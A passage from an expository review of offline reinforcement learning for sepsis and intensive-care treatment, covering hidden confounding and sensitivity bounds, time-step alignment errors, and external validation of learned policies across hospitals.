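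The simulated doctors knew everything about each patient and deviated from the best treatment only 5 percent of the time. The researchers generated 1,000 stays, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a policy from what was left. This policy scored higher than the doctors under both weighted importance sampling and a model-based estimate, but did much worse than them when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

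The check estimates what would have happened to each recorded patient under the new policy. In this kind of model, a patient's next state depends partly on chance. The method infers which chance events would fit what happened to the patient, holds them fixed, and replays the stay with the policy's treatments. The replay is identical to the record until the policy's treatment first differs from the doctor's.

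This requires an assumption that no data can test. Suppose a patient got worse after a dose that carried a 30 percent risk of getting worse, and the policy's dose would have carried a 10 percent risk. Oberst and Sontag assume that changing the treatment can't switch a patient to an outcome unless it makes that outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. Under this assumption, the patient had a two-in-three chance of not getting worse with the policy's dose. Without it, the two risks are compatible with any chance from two in three to certainty.

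Averaged over all patients, the replays were about as overoptimistic as the model-based estimate, but they are useful for choosing which charts to read. In about 10 percent of the stays, the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the policy. In one of these, the policy would have stopped all treatment even though glucose was dangerously low at several steps, an error that a doctor with the full chart would notice at once. The model had no glucose readings, and in its data, patients whose other three signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped.

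A chart review can reveal only what someone wrote down. The review of the heart-bypass patient in Ji and colleagues' replication found signs of fluid in the lungs because the notes recorded them. It would have missed an impression that the doctor acted on but never recorded.

### Putting a number on hidden influence

In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher assumes a limit on how strongly the missing information could have influenced doctors' choices, without identifying that information, and then calculates the best and worst results compatible with the records. The *sensitivity parameter* sets this limit. A value of 1 means no hidden influence, and higher values allow more.

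Namkoong and colleagues calculate bounds of this kind, as do *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) and *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023). *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar number to describe how confounded its test data are. The definitions differ, so the same value can mean different things. Three of the definitions use odds, the probability of giving a treatment divided by the probability of not giving it.

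| Work | Symbol | What it limits | Value for the 100 patients above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namkoong and colleagues | Γ | Odds of treatment at one value of the hidden factor, divided by the odds at another | 4 / 0.25 = 16 |
| Kallus and Zhou | Γ | Odds given the hidden factor, divided by the average odds in that state (or the reverse) | 4 / 1 = 4 |
| Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Λ | The same as Kallus and Zhou | 4 |
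| Pace and colleagues | Γ | Probability of treatment at one value of the hidden factor, divided by the probability at another | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |

Bruns-Smith and Zhou show how to turn Λ into bounds. If doctors choose an action with average probability π in some state, a hidden factor of strength Λ can justify reweighting each recorded outcome by a factor between

π + (1 − π)/Λ and π + Λ(1 − π)

as long as the weights average 1. The worst case puts as much weight as possible on the deaths. For the 100 patients, π is 0.5 for both options. Ignoring sampling error, the bounds on mortality are:

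| Λ | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 42–58% | 27–40% |
| 2 | 37.5–62.5% | 24–48% |
| 4 | 31–69% | 20–57.5% |
| Truth | 35% | 50% |

At Λ = 1.5, the bounds still wrongly favour withholding the drug because the analyst has assumed too little hidden influence. At Λ = 2, the ranges overlap, so the records no longer show which choice is better. At Λ = 4, the correct value for this example, each range contains the true value but is too wide to guide treatment.

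A policy that chooses the option with the better worst case would still withhold the drug, since 57.5 percent is lower than 69. It would also withhold the drug at every other value of Λ. In this example, bounds can remove false confidence but can't identify the right choice.

### What the bounds show for sepsis

Unrecorded factors are much harder to handle when they influence many decisions in a row. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect and half of all patients do well. With Γ = 2, doctors treat the patients who will do well 59 percent of the time at each step, and the others 41 percent of the time. After 13 steps, roughly the length of an average sepsis stay, good outcomes outnumber bad ones by about 90 to 1 among patients treated at every step, so a policy of always treating would look almost perfect.

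The researchers therefore assume that hidden factors affect only one decision. They tested their method on Oberst and Sontag's simulator, where the decision was whether to give antibiotics at the first of at most five steps. They set the true Γ at 5, so doctors gave antibiotics to 69 percent of patients with one value of the hidden factor and 31 percent of those with the other. Their bounds supported the correct conclusion that antibiotics help for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a cruder bound stopped supporting it at 1.75.

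That result is useful for a first dose of antibiotics, after which staff may follow a standard protocol. It is less relevant to fluids and vasopressors, because doctors reassess the patient before each new dose. The method also becomes unreliable beyond about ten steps, when too few recorded patients match the policy.

Kallus and Zhou allow a hidden factor to influence every decision. Their bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value in the range fits both the data and the assumptions. But they assume that treatment doesn't change the hidden factor. Frailty at admission roughly meets this condition, but goals of care don't, since families often reconsider them when treatment fails. The method estimates average reward over an endless process, which doesn't suit a hospital stay well because the stay ends in discharge or death. They tested it on a random walk and a nine-square grid, not on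 sepsis. They recommend using such bounds to judge whether more data or a randomised trial is worthwhile, not as a replacement for either.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied their method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 actions and up to 11 steps. Discharge earned +1 and death −1. Under standard evaluation, the learned policy had a strongly positive value for most patients. Setting Λ = 2 makes a modest allowance for hidden factors. If doctors treat half the patients in a state, it lets a hidden factor move that share to between a third and two thirds. At this setting, the policy's average worst-case value was slightly below zero, which roughly means that deaths would outnumber discharges.

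The researchers also trained a policy to do as well as possible in the worst case. At Λ = 2 its average value was above zero, but the starting states of nearly 1,000 patients had values of −1 or lower. A value of −1 means certain death, so for these patients the bound is no more informative than having no data. At Λ = 3, most values were negative.

As Λ rose from 1 to 2.5, the policy trained in this way left many more patients untreated, gave fluid alone to fewer, and gave both treatments to more than ten times as many. Protecting a policy against hidden confounding therefore doesn't necessarily make its doses moderate or keep it close to ordinary practice.

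Some of the pessimism comes from the method. With more than two actions, the worst cases for different actions may be unable to occur together, so the bounds can be wider than necessary. The bounds also widen with the number of steps. In a simplified model that Bruns-Smith and Zhou analysed, the gap between the ordinary and worst-case values grows in proportion to the number of steps if disturbances die away, and exponentially if they compound. A patient whose organs are failing one after another may be closer to the compounding case.

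Yet the method also makes the optimistic assumption that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step. Frailty and limits on treatment persist from one step to the next, so even these wide bounds may not contain the true value.

### Penalising treatments whose effects are ambiguous

Pace and colleagues account for hidden confounding when training a policy. They fit several models to the records, each with its own version of the hidden factor. All the models reproduce what doctors did and how patients fared, but they can give different predictions of what a new policy would achieve. For the 100 patients, a model with no hidden factor and a harmful drug fits the bottom row of the table, and so does a model with hidden severity and a helpful drug.

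The researchers call the variance between such models *delphic uncertainty*. More data can't remove it, unlike uncertainty from small samples. During training, they subtract it from the target value of each action:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u is the delphic uncertainty and λ sets the penalty's strength. The method adds this penalty to conservative Q-learning, which already lowers the value of poorly covered actions.

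*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* tested its penalised policy on a version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden. Delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment in this test whose effects diabetes confounded. The policy did better than the standard methods, especially when the hidden confounding was strong.

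The real data came from more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, not all of them for sepsis. The researchers hid known variables from the algorithms, then brought them back for evaluation, where a higher score is better.

| Hidden variables | Γ | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 66.5 ± 0.9 |
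| Sepsis diagnosis | 2.8 | 65.4 ± 0.7 | 66.2 ± 1.0 |
| None | 1 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.1 |

The penalty helped when the missing information mattered a lot and made little difference otherwise. Six clinicians who compared treatment choices without knowing their source also tended to support the method.

Λ = 2 is small, judging by these Γ values. By the definitions above, a factor with a Γ over 4 in Pace's sense must have a Λ over 2. Ten of the 14 variables have a Γ over 4, including body weight at 8.3. Γ is a maximum, so a few unusual situations may inflate it, and the data differ from MIMIC-III. Still, an unrecorded factor as influential as weight would exceed the level at which Bruns-Smith and Zhou's learned policy had a negative worst-case value.

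For the bottom row of the table, where Γ is 1, the researchers removed nothing from the data. The data used to train and score the policies still lacked the doctors' bedside impressions. The experiment can therefore show how well the penalty handles a missing age or diagnosis, but not how well it handles unrecorded information.

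## How time steps and data alignment change what is learned

Processing can also mislead an algorithm by putting recorded information in the wrong place. Hospitals record measurements and doses at irregular times, and most sepsis studies sort them into four-hour steps. A doctor may respond to a fall in blood pressure within minutes, so one step can contain the fall, the treatment and the recovery.

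### A drug given for a normal blood pressure

Suppose a man with sepsis has had a steady mean arterial pressure of 76 all night, without vasopressors. In the morning it drops.

| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 76 | None |
| 08:30 | 74 | None |
| 09:00 | 58 | None |
| 09:30 | 52 | Norepinephrine starts at 09:35, at 0.1 µg/kg/min |
| 10:00 | 66 | Norepinephrine continues |
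| 10:30 | 72 | Norepinephrine continues |
| 11:00 | 74 | Norepinephrine continues |
| 11:30 | 76 | Norepinephrine continues |

The eight pressure readings average 68.5, above the usual target of 65. The dose is level 3 on the AI Clinician's vasopressor scale. The processed record therefore shows a patient with an acceptable pressure who received a moderate dose of a vasopressor, and it omits the reading of 52 that was the reason for the drug.

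In 2019, Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician's four-hour summaries are adequate for white blood cell counts but not for blood pressure, because vasopressors act almost at once. They warned that the algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

The opposite error can also occur. In the processed data, the man's overnight step reads "pressure 76, no drug", and the next step has an average pressure of 68.5. If his pressure had stayed at 52 after 09:30, that average would have been 58.5. The algorithm credits the decision to give no drug overnight with the ten points that the norepinephrine added.

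### When the state already contains the result

A state should describe the patient before the doctor chooses a dose. If the state and the dose come from the same four-hour window, the state includes measurements taken after the dose. Tang and colleagues describe this misalignment in *Off by a Beat*, a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. Frost, Vaidya and Harris call the result look-ahead bias in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026).

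A made-up experiment shows how much damage it can do. Of 200 patients with low blood pressure, 100 chosen at random get a vasopressor, so hidden differences between the groups don't affect the results. Blood pressure recovers in 60 of the treated patients and 20 of the untreated ones. Patients whose pressure recovers are much more likely to live, but the drug's side effects kill five in every 100 patients who take it. The state is the pressure recorded after the treatment decision, in the same time step.

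| Pressure in the record | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 51 (85%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Low | 40 | 18 (45%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All patients | 100 | 69 (69%) | 100 | 58 (58%) |

The drug raises survival by 11 percentage points, but within each of the two recorded states it appears to lower survival by five points, so the algorithm learns never to give it. The drug helps by moving patients from the "low" row to the "normal" row. Because the algorithm takes the row as given, it picks up only the drug's side effects. More patients or a fuller list of variables wouldn't help, because the error comes from when the pressure was measured.

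The misalignment also causes a problem at the bedside, because at 08:00 nobody knows what the average pressure between 08:00 and noon will be. Staff would have to enter readings from the previous four hours, although the system was trained on readings that partly reflect the treatment it is supposed to recommend.

### Taking the state from the step before

The proposed correction is to shift the data by one step. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) defines the state for step *k* as a summary of everything known up to the end of that window, and the action as the treatment given in the next window. This ensures that no measurement in the state comes after the dose.

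For the man in the timeline, the shifted record pairs the overnight pressure of 76 with the norepinephrine he received between 08:00 and noon, and the next state has a pressure of 68.5. The drug therefore appears to have been given when his pressure was normal and to have caused the fall that actually prompted the treatment.

Frost and colleagues call this *causal inversion*, and measured how common it is among 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV on continuous insulin infusions. They looked for changes staff made to the insulin rate after an abnormal blood glucose reading. They found 39,342 increases after high readings, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 reductions after low readings, with a median delay of eight minutes. With shifted data, more than 70 percent of these pairs of readings and rate changes were inverted even with one-hour steps, and the share rose as the steps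 got longer.

Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. If a reading and the response to it are 14 minutes apart, and the boundaries between steps fall at random, the chance that both fall in the same one-hour step is 1 − 14/60, or 77 percent. For a four-hour step, it is 94 percent. Vasopressor decisions may well follow readings about as quickly, though Frost and colleagues did not measure them.

Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose. For example, a dangerously low reading of 3 millimoles per litre and a later reading of 9 average to a normal 6.

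Lu and colleagues used a more exact correction in their 2020 study of deep Q-networks. They began with one-hour steps, but if a treatment started partway through a step, they ended the step at that moment and moved any later measurements to the next one. In the timeline, the step ending at 09:35 contains the readings of 58 and 52, so the state has a pressure of 55 and the action is norepinephrine, which matches what the doctor saw and did. Lu and colleagues noted that this procedure was rare in reinforcement learning.

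Averaging measurements over time can bias estimates of a treatment's effect, even when the timing of every treatment is preserved. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, simulated a fluctuating measurement and a treatment that was more likely when recent readings were low. They averaged the measurements over windows of different lengths, kept the full sequence of treatments, and gave their models every fact about the system except the treatment's effect. With windows of 20 or 25 time points, the models estimated part of that effect with the wrong sign. A model that used the original times estimated it correctly, as did every model when treatment didn't depend on the readings.

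Schulam and Saria classify the problem as a kind of confounding because the doctor acted on a particular reading, and averaging removes that reading from the data.

### One, two, four and eight hours

Shorter steps lose less of this detail. They also let a policy respond sooner, but the extra flexibility makes it less stable when data are limited. Lu and colleagues compared one-hour and four-hour steps, both of which they considered defensible for sepsis. With four-hour steps, their network recommended vasopressors 40 percent more often than with one-hour steps, and fluid alone 34 percent less often. When they replaced the part of the network that summarises a patient's history with another standard design, four-hour steps instead raised total fluid use by 20 percent and made the highest fluid dose more than twice as common. They knew of no medical or statistical reason to prefer one design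 to the other.

They also found that the state needs to include the treatment the patient has already had. When they left it out, their one-hour policy recommended a vasopressor at every step. This information is probably more important with shorter steps, since a litre of fluid given over four hours becomes four separate decisions when each step is one hour.

Sun and Tang were the first to systematically compare several step lengths. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, all on shifted data from 18,377 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. They adjusted the fluid levels to the step length so that the top level always meant at least 500 mL per hour. For training, they used batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out actions that clinicians would rarely have chosen in a similar state.

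A policy that decides every hour can't be compared directly with one that decides every eight hours, because each would normally be scored on differently processed data. Sun and Tang therefore tested every policy on all four versions of the test data. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its dose for four steps. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they assumed its first dose continued for all four hours.

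The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a score is an estimated survival percentage. Clinicians scored 94.09. The table gives results from weighted importance sampling for the more stable of two versions of the training method, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Step used in training | Score on one-hour data | Effective sample size | Score on four-hour data | Effective sample size |
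|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall. Their results support this only weakly, because all the intervals in each column overlap and a four-hour policy has the highest score, although that score is based on the equivalent of just 26 of the roughly 2,750 patients in the test set. On four-hour data, the first three policies are nearly tied. Testing on four-hour data also removes the main advantage of a short step, because a one-hour policy can't change its dose when the patient changes.

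The other version of the method used a neural network during training to estimate what clinicians would do. With this version, the effective sample size fell below the researchers' chosen minimum in nine of 16 tests, and shorter steps no longer had a consistent advantage. The recommended doses also differed substantially from clinicians' doses, which Sun and Tang acknowledge may limit their clinical use.

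Step length affects the policy's evaluation scores as well as the policy itself. Survivors' records lasted 45.7 hours on average, or about 46 one-hour decisions but only 11 or 12 four-hour ones. Each extra decision is another chance for the policy to differ from the clinicians, so the effective sample size in the validation data reached at most 80 with one-hour steps but more than 350 with eight-hour steps. Eight-hour steps therefore give the most precise-looking scores, even though they blur treatment the most.

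### A simulated diabetes trial

Researchers can't tell from hospital records alone whether a step length leads to worse treatment. Frost and colleagues used a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, in which they could run each policy and observe the results. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal studies of insulin devices.

The study used 18 virtual patients for training, six for validation and six for the final test. A trained program that was competent but imperfect stood in for the clinician. It set the insulin rate at irregular intervals, from ten minutes to two hours, and produced ten million time steps of records. The researchers made four versions of the data. One kept the original decision times, one treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and the other two averaged the data into two-hour or four-hour steps, with the state taken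 from the previous step. They trained three standard algorithms on each version and ran every combination 50 times.

Conservative Q-learning and a related method, implicit Q-learning, clearly beat the simulated clinician when trained on data with the original times. With four-hour data, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60 percent worse than they did with the original times. Results with two-hour data were in between, but still no better than the clinician's. Among the policies trained on altered data, only implicit Q-learning with ten-minute decisions beat the clinician, and only slightly.

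Retrospective evaluation did not detect the harm. For policies trained on data averaged over two or four hours, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's, but in the simulator those policies matched the clinician or did worse. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on data that hadn't been averaged. A policy trained on averaged records exploits sequences of events that never happened, and an evaluation that uses those records relies on the same sequences.

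In an earlier version of the paper, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), Frost and colleagues propose three mechanisms for the failures. First, averaging creates false patient histories, including inverted ones and doses that nobody gave. Second, changing the decision times trains the policy on the wrong intervals between decisions, so it may choose a high insulin rate meant for ten minutes that then has to run for two hours. Third, errors compound when a policy makes more decisions, so the shortest possible steps are not necessarily the best. With ten-minute steps, a two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate choices, and each mistake can take the patient further from the training data.

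Their own solution is to keep the original times and use a *semi-Markov decision process*, a framework in which the wait between decisions can vary. The target for learning the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision, r is the discounted reward collected during the wait, and V(s′) is the value of the state at that next decision. With equal steps this reduces to the ordinary formula.

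It is uncertain how far the results apply to sepsis. The simulated clinician's decision times were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The simulator also has only a few measurements, so averaging may destroy a larger share of the useful information than it would in a hospital record. Unlike the AI Clinician, none of the three algorithms builds a model of how patients change. Finally, the four-hour policies had to act every ten minutes or at irregular intervals of up to two hours in the simulator, so some of the loss may come from using a policy at a different pace from the one it learned.

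### The case for four hours

Komorowski and colleagues conceded in their 2019 reply to Jeter that a four-hour time step is "quite coarse". They defended it as an initial compromise with the available data and said later versions might use shorter steps. They also argued that rapid correction of blood pressure was not the problem they wanted to solve. Other groups were already building systems that respond to each fall in pressure, but such systems automate what doctors already try to do and don't help with slower decisions about how much fluid a patient needs overall or how to balance it with vasopressors.

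The argument about data is partly convincing. Vital signs in MIMIC-III are recorded roughly hourly, and many blood tests are less frequent, so a record with one-hour steps would repeat old laboratory values much of the time. Dividing each four-hour step into four would also produce four times as many rows without adding any patients. The AI Clinician's five-count rule would become easier to pass, since one patient on a steady dose for five hours could supply all five examples.

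Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026 and found that 43 had converted their data to regular intervals, while only three had tested a policy prospectively in people. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) still uses four-hour steps for sepsis, with processing code copied from an earlier project. *medR* (2026) uses one-hour steps and fills gaps by carrying old values forward.

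A shortage of data can justify long steps, but not taking the state and the dose from the same step, because researchers can fix that without collecting more data. They can shift the state back one step, or end it at the moment of treatment as Lu and colleagues did. With four-hour steps, though, a shifted state is a poor guide to urgent treatment, because its newest reading is four hours old by the end of the step in which the dose is given.

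## Testing learned policies on other hospitals' patients

A policy trained at one hospital may have learned that hospital's habits along with the effects of treatment. Researchers check for this with external validation, which means testing the policy on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The AI Clinician's developers used eRI, the multi-hospital archive, and later groups have tested policies on patients from Amsterdam and Pittsburgh.

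### What a second hospital can show

A model that predicts deaths can be checked directly against patient outcomes at a new hospital. If it gives 100 patients there a 20 percent risk of death and 35 of them die, its estimates were too low. A treatment policy can't be checked this directly, because the new hospital's doctors didn't follow it either. External validation of a policy is therefore another off-policy evaluation, with all the weaknesses of the methods already described.

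Testing a policy on another hospital's patients removes one source of error, luck in the training data. If six patients in Boston happened to survive an unusual dose, there is no reason to expect the same coincidence elsewhere. But confounding can recur at the new hospital. In the earlier example of 100 patients, hidden severity made a helpful vasopressor look harmful. A second hospital whose doctors also kept the drug mainly for severe cases would produce the same error. If doctors there instead gave it to half of each severity group, mortality would be 35 percent with the drug and 50 percent without it, which would reveal the error. A test is most informative where doctors treat similar patients differently.

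*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a policy also has to work in the states patients reach after it has changed their treatment. The further its doses are from past practice, the less information any hospital's records contain about those states. The paper recommends that external tests vary other conditions as well as the hospital, including the calendar period, staffing, treatment protocols, recording systems and available treatments.

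### The eRI test

The eRI archive held more than 3.3 million admissions to 459 intensive care units. Komorowski's team needed reliable records of fluid and vasopressor doses, because a missing entry can look the same as no treatment. They expected at least six records a day, one for each four-hour step, and dropped a hospital's data for any year in which the average was lower. These checks left 128 units, and further exclusions reduced the data to 79,073 admissions.

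| | MIMIC-III | eRI |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 17,083 | 79,073 |
| Intensive care units | 5 | 128 |
| Average first SOFA score | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Main diagnosis of sepsis or pneumonia | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Main diagnosis of heart or circulatory disease | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Received vasopressors | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| Died in hospital | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Died within 90 days | 18.9% | Not available |

The eRI patients had lower SOFA scores at the start but died in hospital more often, so the two groups differed in ways that the score doesn't measure. At least 47 percent of the eRI admissions were to non-teaching hospitals, whereas all the training data came from a teaching hospital.

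The team also had to change the timing and the outcome. In MIMIC-III, they set each patient's time window around the onset of sepsis. The eRI archive was too large for that, so they took patients who developed sepsis within 36 hours of admission and used the first 72 hours of the stay. The archive didn't record 90-day mortality, so they used deaths in hospital. Judging by the MIMIC-III figures, about 40 percent of deaths within 90 days happen after discharge, and the team counted those patients as survivors in the eRI test. They checked that the method performed well in MIMIC-III with either outcome, but that check can't establish how the eRI patients fared after discharge.

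The AI policy's estimated value was far above the clinicians', though it implies an implausibly low death rate. The other main result compared the doses patients received with those the policy advised. The team counted a vasopressor dose as a match if it was within 0.02 µg/kg/min or 10 percent of the advice, whichever was smaller. For fluid, the margin was 10 mL per hour or 10 percent. Patients whose doses matched had the lowest mortality, and the team reported that mortality rose as doses moved further above or below the advice. Among patients who received too little vasopressor by the policy's standard, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min. Even with 79,073 admissions, this pattern is weak support for the advice, because policies that recommend random doses or no treatment can produce much the same curve.

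### The dispute over the eRI data

Jeter and colleagues doubted that eRI was a valid test. They pointed out that the first round of exclusions had removed 1.66 million patients, about half the archive, for missing data, and that only 2.3 percent of the archive reached the final analysis. They also noted that a day's six dose records could all fall within a single hour, leaving the other five time steps blank. By comparison, MIMIC-III averaged 20.4 fluid records and 31.1 vasopressor records a day.

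Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had deliberately excluded any hospital whose data were in doubt. Many hospitals stored vital signs, laboratory results and prescriptions but not the actual rates at which infusion pumps ran. The archive also contained more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. They argued that whether a hospital had the staff to connect a computer system was unlikely to affect how its patients responded to fluid.

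This is a reasonable defence of the results within the 128 units, because the team chose hospitals by their record-keeping, not by how their patients fared. But 72 percent of the units didn't store good enough dose data for the test. A hospital considering such a system would need to know that, since the policy uses past doses to work out a patient's state.

Jeter's group calculated from the published patient counts that 83.5 percent of eRI patients had sepsis, compared with 31.4 percent in MIMIC-III, and called the eRI figure absurd. The developers answered that this calculation left out 901,383 patients who had received no antibiotics or had no samples taken to test for infection. The 107,450 sepsis cases are 83.5 percent of the total without those patients (128,630) and 10.4 percent of the total with them (1,030,013). Neither figure is the true rate for eRI as a whole, because the developers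 had already excluded other patients, but the 83.5 percent figure is not evidence of a faulty definition of sepsis.

Jeter's group found that the dose curves differed between MIMIC-III and eRI. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than the policy advised, but in eRI an average shortfall of as much as 1.2 litres made no visible difference to mortality. The vasopressor curves also differed substantially.

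The developers gave several reasons. The MIMIC-III curve was noisy because it covered only 3,417 patients, with few at the extremes. A model should also be expected to do better on data from its own hospital. Finally, trials had not established whether restricting fluid is harmful, and the results of one, CLASSIC, suggested a benefit.

All of this is plausible, but it weakens the curve as evidence for the fluid advice. If eRI patients who received less fluid than advised did just as well, the test gives no reason to think they needed more, though it doesn't show that the advice was wrong. Jeter and colleagues accept that differences in patients' other illnesses, or in how soon they received antibiotics, could affect the curves.

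### From Boston to Amsterdam

In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment* (2020), Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues trained a deep Q-network policy on the American MIMIC database and tested it on AmsterdamUMCdb, a Dutch intensive-care database. They compared the two populations using SOFA scores and a technique that plots each patient as a point, with similar patients close together. Both the patients and the doctors' treatment differed markedly between the databases.

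The policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment in both places. Like the AI Clinician, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid. The researchers also inspected its advice at different phases of sepsis and found that it started treatment adequately and gave more to sicker patients. They took this as a sign of safe and reliable behaviour.

The difference in practice makes Amsterdam a more useful test site than a similar American hospital would be. But the scores come from off-policy evaluation. Giving more treatment to sicker patients is also a low standard, because a policy that always recommended twice the right dose would meet it.

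Ren and Liao ran their sepsis models on MIMIC-IV without retraining and call this external validation. However, MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital as their original data, so they tested the models on newer records but not on another hospital's patients. On one of their audit scores, where lower is better, the decision transformer scored 0.10 and the more constrained model 0.01, a wider gap than on the original data. This suggests that some policies become less dependable as records change within one hospital, but the audit measures how the advice responds to altered readings, not whether patients would survive. Ren and Liao add that other researchers have had similar trouble moving policies from intensive care to new clinical settings.

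### When to start vasopressin

A more detailed transfer study concerns a narrower decision, when to start vasopressin. Doctors may add this second vasopressor when norepinephrine doesn't raise blood pressure enough, but no trial has established the best time to do so. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals who had septic shock and were already receiving norepinephrine.

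Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy chooses only whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combines survival in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. The researchers tested it on 628 other California patients and on three outside datasets, the largest from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). The UPMC data covered critically ill patients anywhere in the hospital, while the other two covered only intensive care.

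| Outside dataset | Patients | Died in hospital | Clinicians started vasopressin | Policy would start it | Norepinephrine dose when clinicians started (µg/kg/min) | Dose when policy would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, one hospital | 3,056 | 38% | 48% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU, 208 hospitals | 910 | 28% | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| UPMC, 18 hospitals | 6,251 | 43% | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

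The three datasets span 227 hospitals, but 208 are in eICU. It supplied only 910 patients, an average of about 4.4 per hospital. More than 90 percent of the outside patients came from UPMC or the Boston hospital.

The policy earned an estimated 31 points more reward than clinicians by weighted importance sampling (95 percent interval 15 to 52). For the 628 California patients alone, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The researchers also compared deaths between patients whose treatment matched the policy in each hour and those whose treatment didn't, after reweighting the patients to balance recorded differences. The odds of death in hospital were 19 percent lower when treatment matched (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were about half as high, and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

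The policy recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients to whom clinicians also gave it at some point, but clinicians started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them. If all 2,362 were in the outside datasets, the published totals imply that there were 509 outside patients for whom neither the policy nor clinicians started it. Together, these 338 and 509 patients would be the only ones whose treatment followed the policy throughout, about 8 percent of the 10,217 outside patients. An importance-sampling score would depend mainly on them.

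Part of the extra reward may also come from how the reward is defined, because vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, and a lower dose earns reward whether or not it helps the patient live. The comparison of deaths doesn't have this problem, but it depends on modelling choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1, meaning no effect. The result was also no longer statistically significant with two-hour time steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

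Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that an unobserved confounder could explain the lower mortality if it were associated with both following the policy and death by a risk ratio of at least 1.46 each. By the same standard formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. The data didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Either could plausibly be a confounder that strong.

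The researchers also looked for associations that shouldn't exist, such as one between following the policy and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block. They found none. But hidden severity would raise deaths in odd and even blocks alike, so this check couldn't have detected it.

The policy would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of the outside patients, while doctors started it in 31 percent. At least 56 percent of all the outside patients would therefore have received a drug that their doctors never gave them. The researchers call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

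### Why a policy may fail elsewhere

The tests in eRI, Amsterdam and the OVISS hospitals all favoured the learned policy, but similar tests can also give a high score to a policy of never treating anyone, which makes these results less reassuring. The clearest evidence of failed transfer comes from models that predict sepsis but don't recommend treatment. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies in which sepsis prediction algorithms often performed worse after hospitals introduced them.

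Patient mix is one cause. *Transportability and implementation challenges of early warning scores* describes an attempt to move a septic shock predictor from MIMIC-III to a hospital in Utrecht. Sepsis occurred in 31.9 percent of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III and 14.2 percent in Utrecht. Such a difference can make a predictor's risk estimates inaccurate, but it matters less to a policy if the state describes each patient well, since the right dose for a patient doesn't depend on how many similar patients the hospital treats.

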